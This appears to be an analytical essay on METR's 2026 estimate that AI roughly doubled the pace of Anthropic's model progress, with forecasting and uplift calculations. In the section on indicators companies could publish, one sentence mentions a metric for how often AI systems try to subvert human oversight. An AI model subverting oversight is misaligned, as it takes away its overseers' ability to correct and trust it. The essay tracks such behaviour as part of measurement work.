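Those internal scores come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR studied the company from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power used for training, staff numbers and AI use. They did not try the unreleased models.

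Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were a factor of 1.3 or 3.

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
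| With models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 |

The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumed distribution of benchmark task difficulty. Changing that assumption moves the estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit about equally well. An acceleration of 1.1 would be too small to notice in a year of scores. The benchmark data make some acceleration likely, but the conclusion that the pace has doubled also depends on evidence that METR was not allowed to publish.

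Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August, it said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version of the same report, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

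### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration as it stood in October 2026. It thought other factors had probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the steeper trend. It could check this directly because it had access to Anthropic's figures for total training computing power and for each type of training. Computing power kept growing, but the old trend already reflects steady growth, so only faster growth could explain a steeper trend.

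The evidence for AI's share of the acceleration is weaker. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence and that Anthropic's staff disagreed on the question.

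Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that METR's figures imply AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. That matches raising the total acceleration (2) to the power of AI's share (0.8), which gives 1.74. The result is sensitive to both inputs.

| Total acceleration | If AI caused half of it | If AI caused 80% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.14 | 1.23 |
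| 2 times | 1.41 | 1.74 |
| 3 times | 1.73 | 2.41 |

METR would not have been surprised by any of the three totals, so AI's contribution could range from barely noticeable to more than a doubling. Lifland and colleagues nevertheless changed their forecasts a great deal, and now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027.

Even at the high end, this would mostly be people working faster with AI's help. METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs of such contributions. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers that the researchers themselves must have sped up by much more than a factor of two.

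### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the full version, notes that the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are missing too.

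Anthropic told METR that it wanted to protect information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, made a similar argument in public and agreed with many of the findings. McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

This secrecy matters most for the 80% attribution. Outsiders can roughly check the acceleration against Anthropic's public scores, but they have to take the attribution on trust. They also can't check METR's finding, reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Even the full evidence might not settle these questions, because METR says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

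METR had some reasons to be impartial. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that donations fund it and that it takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. But METR depends on companies for access, and it acknowledged that it could lose some of that access by criticising the redactions. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

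### Other readings of Anthropic's acceleration

The most serious alternative explanation is that Anthropic's acceleration in 2025 was a late version of the one in 2024. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running collection of posts that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) broke down the public ECI scores by company. The 2024 acceleration was mostly OpenAI's. The scores of Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the industry's best score should now be rising about four times as fast as it did before 2024. Instead, each company seems to have doubled its pace once. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that the cause may be the same both times, with Anthropic expanding its reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

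OpenAI's public scores are consistent with this reading. Its researchers also had coding agents, but its scores improved at about the same average pace from October 2025 to August 2026 as in the year before. However, public scores may lag behind the company's internal work.

METR's finding on computing power doesn't by itself rule out the idea, because the computing power used for reinforcement learning could grow tenfold from a small base without much effect on the total. But METR saw separate figures for each type of training and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. METR also suspects that other factors mattered more at the start, so a late switch to a better training method could have begun the acceleration before AI assistance became the main cause.

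A slow baseline could also exaggerate the change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scored 141.8 on ECI, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 146.9 seven months later, a rate of 8.6 points a year, well below the industry's. If Anthropic was temporarily behind, part of its later growth was catching up. Adding other developers' models makes the comparison less sensitive to one company's slow period, which may be why the estimate falls to 1.4. METR's other explanation for the lower figure is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. In that case, the competitors' scores overstate their progress and 1.4 is too low. The two explanations imply quite different accelerations, and the published data aren't enough to tell which is right.

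Saturated benchmarks make the recent scores less reliable. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly close to their ceilings. In the ECI formula, with a slope of 0.1, a model gains 1.2 points of capability when it improves from 50% to 53% on a benchmark, but 9.5 points when it improves from 95% to 98%. Near the ceiling, a few questions or answer-key mistakes can therefore look like months of progress. This could raise or lower the estimate. It also helps explain why the result depends so much on assumed task difficulty, since few remaining tasks are hard enough to show how far apart the best models are.

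The acceleration may also be confined to tasks that computers can check. METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks. In Kinniment and colleagues' November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models are weaker at judgement than at coding, but not whether their judgement is improving more slowly. Even an acceleration limited to coding could still matter for AI research, which involves a lot of coding.

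### What a second break adds

Suppose Anthropic's growth rate did double. With about one ordinary break every four years, any given year would have a 22% chance of containing one even without feedback.

A forecaster might start with a 20% belief that feedback is active and be certain that active feedback would produce a break within the year. Seeing a break should then raise that belief to 53%. With a fixed-drift noise model, which gives such a change a probability of only 0.1%, the same observation would raise it to 99.6%. Most of that near-certainty would come from ignoring an earlier change in the growth rate that happened without automated research.

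## Early signs that would separate noise from feedback

Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, according to METR's main analysis, but scores alone can't show why. Evidence from inside the laboratories could help, and it could arrive sooner, because researchers would be working faster for months before their new models appear in public scores.

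A burst of fast progress could come from chance, a one-off change of method like the switch to reasoning models in 2024, or feedback.

### What each explanation predicts

| Evidence | Lucky draw | One-off change of method | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead over the old trend | Disappears if it was a measurement error, otherwise stays the same size | Grows while developers scale up the method, then levels off | Keeps growing |
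| Growth rate | Returns to the old rate | Rises once and may fall back later | Keeps rising, unless ideas get harder to find too quickly |
| Where progress speeds up | Anywhere | Wherever developers adopt the method | Where AI does most of the research |
| Computing power | No change in trend | May shift to a new kind of training | More goes to running AI for researchers |
| Generation time | Varies by chance | No lasting change | Shrinks until training or experiments can't go any faster |

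If the gains last for several releases, they were probably not a measurement error. But either a new training method or feedback can keep a series above its old trend for years. A growth rate that keeps rising is better evidence of feedback, though even a clean doubling can take several months to detect. Ord's result also means that a rise over a limited period can't show how long the rise will continue.

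Comparing laboratories or teams that use AI to different degrees can help show whether AI assistance or a new training method caused an acceleration. If a training method caused it, each laboratory should speed up when it adopts the method, whatever tools its researchers use. If AI assistance caused it, progress should speed up most where AI does most of the work. This comparison could mislead because the most successful teams may also get the best models first. A laboratory could avoid this problem by giving a new model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks early, then comparing how much each team improves its part of the training process.

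Faster growth in the computing power used for training is a fourth possible explanation, though METR has ruled it out for Anthropic. Laboratories also use computing power to run AI agents for their researchers, and growth in that use is part of the feedback loop. Figures on computing power are therefore useful only if they separate training, experiments and internal AI use.

Public release dates are a poor measure of generation time because companies don't release every model. Brinsa points out that METR's assessment dated each unreleased model by when most Anthropic employees got access to it. That is roughly when a model can start to influence research on its successor. Even with these dates, a forecaster should measure the time it takes to gain a fixed number of points rather than the time between models, which would shrink without any acceleration if a company split the same progress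 into more frequent updates.

### Asking researchers and testing them

The most direct measure of the feedback is researcher uplift, which is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match their output with it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that at an uplift of 4, a company would value its AI tools as much as having its technical staff do everything four times as fast without them, including meetings and thinking. That is worth more than four times as many staff, who would duplicate some of each other's work.

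The easiest way to estimate uplift is to ask staff how much more they produce. In Anthropic's own survey in March 2026, the median answer was a fourfold increase in output. By October, staff were reporting an average of about twelvefold in informal Slack polls, answered with emoji reactions. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence, and the Redwood Research post described even a true uplift of fourfold as very unlikely when Anthropic reported it.

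METR's 2025 trial is the main reason to distrust such answers. Open-source developers worked through issues in software projects, and METR randomly chose which issues they could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower, so they had overestimated their speed by a factor of roughly 1.5.

The models in that trial are now far out of date, and some of the developers had little experience with AI tools. METR would need a new trial to measure the uplift from current models. But Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, reports that METR could no longer run one because developers so strongly preferred working with AI. If the people who benefit most refuse to work without AI, a trial on those who remain will underestimate the uplift. Participants in METR's later survey work reported an average uplift of about 2, but that figure has the same weakness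 as other self-reports.

Small surveys can also fail in more ordinary ways. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the staff survey behind it provided little evidence. It criticised the sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument didn't account for a possible large acceleration before full automation.

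### From merged code to researcher uplift

Uplift can also be inferred from what researchers produce. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI agents. Output per person was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models began to work longer on their own. This timing is what we would expect from feedback, but Anthropic cautions that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

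In July 2026, Kwa worked out what the figure could imply about research. In the simplest version of his model, research output depends on coding and on everything else, such as thinking, planning and discussing results. If researchers spent a share c of their time on coding before AI, and AI multiplies their code by M without helping with anything else, then

researcher uplift = M^c.

With c = 0.5 and M = 8, the uplift is √8, or about 2.8. Kwa chose c = 0.5 because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked considered reasonable.

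This formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1. If the two are poor substitutes, extra code is worth less. But researchers would then also have moved time from coding to the work that was holding them back, so AI must have sped up coding by much more than eightfold for them to produce eight times as much code. This larger speedup nearly offsets the lower value of the extra code.

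| Elasticity | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The close agreement is partly a coincidence, because the two effects cancel almost exactly when M is about 7.4. Anthropic knows how its researchers spend their time, so it could check which row of the table is closest to the truth. An elasticity of zero is impossible here, because coding and other work would then have to grow in fixed proportion, and even infinitely fast coding could only double the amount of code.

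Kwa also considered that AI may help less with high-stakes code, which would lower the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. But even a 1.3-fold speed-up in work other than coding would raise the simple estimate from 2.8 to 3.2.

The larger doubts are about how much useful work the eightfold increase in code represents. AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold, which puts the uplift at roughly 2. Kwa doubts that verbose code explains much more of the increase. Output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026, and by then AI was already writing most of the code, in a similar style.

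Researchers may also be writing code they would never have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include code to draw the dependencies between tasks in a project and code to redo a project's entire statistical analysis as a single check. Such code has some value, but much less per line than the code they would have written anyway. People may even spend more time coding than is useful because AI has made it more fun.

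Anthropic describes the figure as the typical engineer's, but Kwa notes that it is total code divided by the number of contributors, so a few very heavy users could account for much of the rise.

Kwa's colleague Nate Rush thinks Kwa relied too much on a single metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase might be only about 2.5-fold. The next table applies Kwa's simple formula to these alternatives and to different shares of time spent coding.

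| Real increase in code | 30% of time on coding | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 4.4-fold | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 2.5-fold | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

The share of time spent coding matters about as much as the quality of the code, and Kwa had only informal opinions about that share. After allowing for these problems, his central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. The merged code is good evidence that AI helps Anthropic's researchers, but it isn't enough to determine whether the help is large enough to change the pace of AI progress.

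Kwa converts the uplift into a research speed-up using a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which labour has a weight of 0.55 and computing power 0.45. An uplift of 2.8 then makes research 2.8^0.55, or 1.8, times as productive. If software therefore improves 1.8 times as fast, and software supplies half of all AI progress, overall progress is only about 1.4 times as fast, a change that noise could hide for years.

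### What AI agents finish by themselves

Completion rates on real research tasks avoid the problem of judging code by its length. Suppose a laboratory's AI agents complete 25% of the research tasks people give them, and 50% half a year later.

As a rough calculation, suppose that all research consisted of such tasks, that the ones AI completed took none of a researcher's time and that failed attempts saved none. Doubling the completion rate from 25% to 50% would then cut the share of the old work that researchers do themselves from three-quarters to half, raising the uplift from about 1.3 (1/0.75) to 2 (1/0.5). The actual uplift could be lower, because people have to write instructions and check results, or higher, because a failed attempt can still be useful.

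The choice of tasks can also distort the trend. Researchers may learn to hand over tasks that suit the agents, which would raise the completion rate even if the agents stayed the same. Or they may hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. A fixed set of tasks would solve this problem but might soon become too easy. Anthropic's success rate on its hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*.

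Completion rates can rise this quickly without changing how fast AI capabilities grow. Feedback requires the completed tasks to help improve the next model, and monitoring a training run may help much less than choosing what to train.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

Kwa started with researchers' output and estimated its effect on progress. Cotra worked backward, asking how much faster AI must have made the researchers at Anthropic if it has doubled the overall pace of progress there.

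| Step | Assumption | Speed-up required |
|---|---|---|
| Overall progress | METR's estimate is right and AI caused the acceleration | 2 |
| Better algorithms | Training computing power keeps growing at its old rate | About 2 to 3 |
| Research labour, at first | Labour and computing power for experiments are equally important | About 4 to 9 |
| Research labour after several months | New ideas have become harder to find, and hiring has not sped up | About 10 |

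To double the overall pace of AI progress, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast, because they are only one source of that progress. If they supplied half of it before, they have to improve three times as fast. If they supplied two thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra widened the range to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

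The next step squares that number, because research output is proportional to the square root of labour when labour and computing power have equal weights. Tripling output therefore takes nine times as much labour. That multiple falls to 4.8 if labour has a weight of 0.7 and rises to 39 if it has a weight of 0.3. If labour were a poor enough substitute for computing power, no amount of extra labour would triple output.

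METR's own uncertainty matters just as much. In the previous section's table, when AI was responsible for 80% of the acceleration, it sped up overall progress by a factor of 1.23, 1.74 or 2.41, depending on the total acceleration. If algorithms supplied half of past progress, these figures imply initial uplifts of about 2, 6 and 15. The last step in Cotra's chain would raise all three uplifts.

Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain but notes that it is close to the 12-fold uplift in the staff polls. The agreement is weak support, because the polls could easily be too high and the chain could have produced many other numbers. The tenfold figure is also hard to reconcile with Kwa's estimate of about 2.5 for the second quarter of 2026. Uplift may have risen quickly by October, or AI may have helped with much more than coding. But Cotra may also have started from too large an acceleration,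 or attributed too much of it to AI. Time records and measurements of uplift from the same months would help decide between these possibilities.

### When more automation only keeps progress level

Cotra's last step implies that faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. That makes these indicators harder to interpret.

The earlier illustration with λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5 shows how much more. Suppose software efficiency doubles once a year when people do all the research. Each doubling makes the next one harder to find, so the workforce has to grow by 64% a year to keep that pace. AI then triples the pace to three doublings a year, which at first takes an uplift of 4.8. To sustain three doublings for a year, labour has to grow by 64% three times, or 4.4-fold in total. Hiring supplies one of those increases and AI has to supply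 the other two, so the uplift must rise from 4.8 to 13 by the end of the year.

| What happens to researcher uplift | Doublings per year at first | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 4.8 | 3 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Rises 2.7-fold each year | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Rises faster than that | 3 | More than 3 | Still rising |

If the uplift stays at 4.8, the pace eventually returns to one doubling a year, with software just over three doublings ahead of its old path. On a chart of scores, this would look much like a one-off change of method, even though AI assistance caused it. If the uplift rises 2.7-fold a year, the chart would show a steeper straight line, although AI is doing far more of the work each year.

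A steady growth rate is therefore poor evidence that feedback is absent. Nor can a forecaster reliably infer from rising automation that progress will accelerate without knowing how quickly ideas are getting harder to find. A forecaster needs to track uplift and capability together. If uplift triples every year while capability grows at a constant rate, the comparison gives a rough measure of how strongly diminishing returns are counteracting the feedback.

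### Indicators that companies could publish

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics for tracking automated research and its effects. They argue that existing benchmarks focus too much on software engineering and may not reflect how much AI helps in practice. Some of the metrics concern human oversight, such as how often AI systems try to subvert it. The table lists the metrics most relevant to telling noise from feedback.

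| Metric | What it could help to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | Whether AI could do more of the work | Success on a test may not carry over to real research |
| Controlled comparisons with and without AI | How much AI speeds up a given task | Expensive, and people may refuse to work without AI |
| Staff surveys | Where researchers think AI helps | People misjudge their own speed |
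| Researchers' use of time | Whether work shifts from coding to planning and checking | Needs careful time records |
| Number of researchers | Whether hiring explains the acceleration | Headcount ignores differences in skill |
| Distribution of computing power | Whether training, experiments or AI agents are growing fastest | Commercially sensitive |
| Capital's share of research spending | Whether spending moves from people to machines | Changes in chip prices and salaries also affect it |

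Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together, because each has different weaknesses. Companies can track headcount, computing power and spending relatively easily, and outsiders can estimate some of these from public sources. Controlled comparisons take much more effort. Where secrecy is a concern, companies could report to a government in confidence, and the government could publish totals for the whole industry.

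The economist William Nordhaus proposed tests for whether the whole economy is nearing explosive growth in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). If computers could replace other inputs easily enough to cause a singularity, capital's share of income should rise towards 100% and productivity growth should speed up. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. But his data came from before AI agents, and a feedback loop inside a few AI companies could become strong long before it showed up in national accounts.

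Some indicators measure past acceleration, while others help predict future acceleration. When METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it asked whether AI had already dramatically accelerated research at Anthropic during the model's development, and whether using the model would do so from then on. METR (2026) based its evaluation mainly on long, difficult tasks, including a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible on a limited budget. Such tests can give warning before the next generation of scores, but they measure what a model can do under test conditions, and researchers may take months to change how they work.

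Access to the data could be the main obstacle. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety research, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic ended the check before METR had reached any conclusion. That split is close to one of the metrics that Chan and colleagues consider easiest for a company to track.

### Anthropic's "twice as fast" threshold

Anthropic has made one of these indicators a formal threshold. According to Cotra's summary of the version of its safety policy that took effect in July 2026, the threshold requires progress to be, or be expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Automated research, rather than computing power or other inputs, must also be a plausible cause of the speedup.

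This definition compares progress with the fastest earlier rate, so one slow period beforehand is less likely to cause a false signal. It also requires the faster progress to be sustained, which excludes a single lucky release. Requiring a plausible cause separates feedback from a new training method, at least in principle, but evidence of the cause is the hardest kind to obtain, and the company itself has most of it.

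| Date in 2026 | Judgement about Anthropic |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic says AI's effect is "well short" of a sustained doubling, and mostly speeds up engineering rather than research judgement |
| August | Anthropic says publicly that research is significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast |
| Early November | Anthropic tells investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR says the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed it already |
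| 6 November | Cotra concludes that Anthropic has crossed it |

METR's judgement concerned models that were about four months old when it was published. METR agreed with Anthropic that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, so the disagreement was about the pace of research and how to describe it. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought its private estimate of just below 2 was more likely to be too high than too low. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

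With estimates this uncertain, a true factor of 1.9 would be almost impossible to tell from one of 2.1, so the exact date of crossing the threshold means little. The delay is a bigger problem for a threshold meant to give early warning, because a company can measure a sustained rate only after it has lasted for a while. If the uplift is rising quickly, progress could be well above twice the old rate before anyone can show that it has doubled.

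Growth in computing power can also obscure how much of a speedup comes from AI. Under Greenblatt's formula, AI has to raise researcher uplift to about 3.5 before research is twice as productive. Kwa calculates that if computing power also grew eightfold over the same period, research would be 5.1 times as fast, although AI alone would only have doubled its productivity. That calculation ignores the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so actual progress would speed up by less.

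### How far an indicator should move a forecast

An indicator is useful only if feedback makes it more likely than the other explanations do. The likelihood ratio measures this as the probability of seeing the indicator if feedback is active, divided by the probability of seeing it if feedback is not. A forecaster multiplies the earlier odds that feedback is active by this ratio to get the new odds.

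Take a forecaster who gives a 5% chance that AI assistance is already raising the growth rate. A laboratory then gives its newest model to randomly chosen teams first, and those teams improve the training process much faster than the others. As an illustration, the forecaster might expect this result 80% of the time if feedback is active and 10% of the time if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 8, and the new odds are

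(5/95) × 8 = 0.42,

which is a probability of about 30%. If the experiment found no difference, the ratio would be 20%/90%, or 0.22, and the probability would fall from 5% to 1.2%.

A survey in which staff say AI makes them several times faster deserves much less weight. If the forecaster expects such answers 90% of the time with feedback and 70% of the time without it, the likelihood ratio is only 1.3, and the survey raises the 5% to 6.3%. Repeating the survey on the same people would add almost nothing, because the same overconfidence would affect both sets of answers. A second experiment at a different laboratory, with the same ratio of 8 and independent errors, would raise the 30% to 77%.

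Even a striking result can be only modest evidence for feedback if feedback models did not predict it either. Lifland and colleagues reported that their most aggressive model had assigned less than a 4% chance to AI progress being at least 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. METR's assessment implied a speedup of about that size. If there was a 1% chance that METR would reach such an estimate without any feedback, the likelihood ratio for that model is below 4, and a 5% belief in it should rise to no more than about 17%. A model with stronger feedback would gain more support from the same result, provided that its supporters had made the prediction beforehand.
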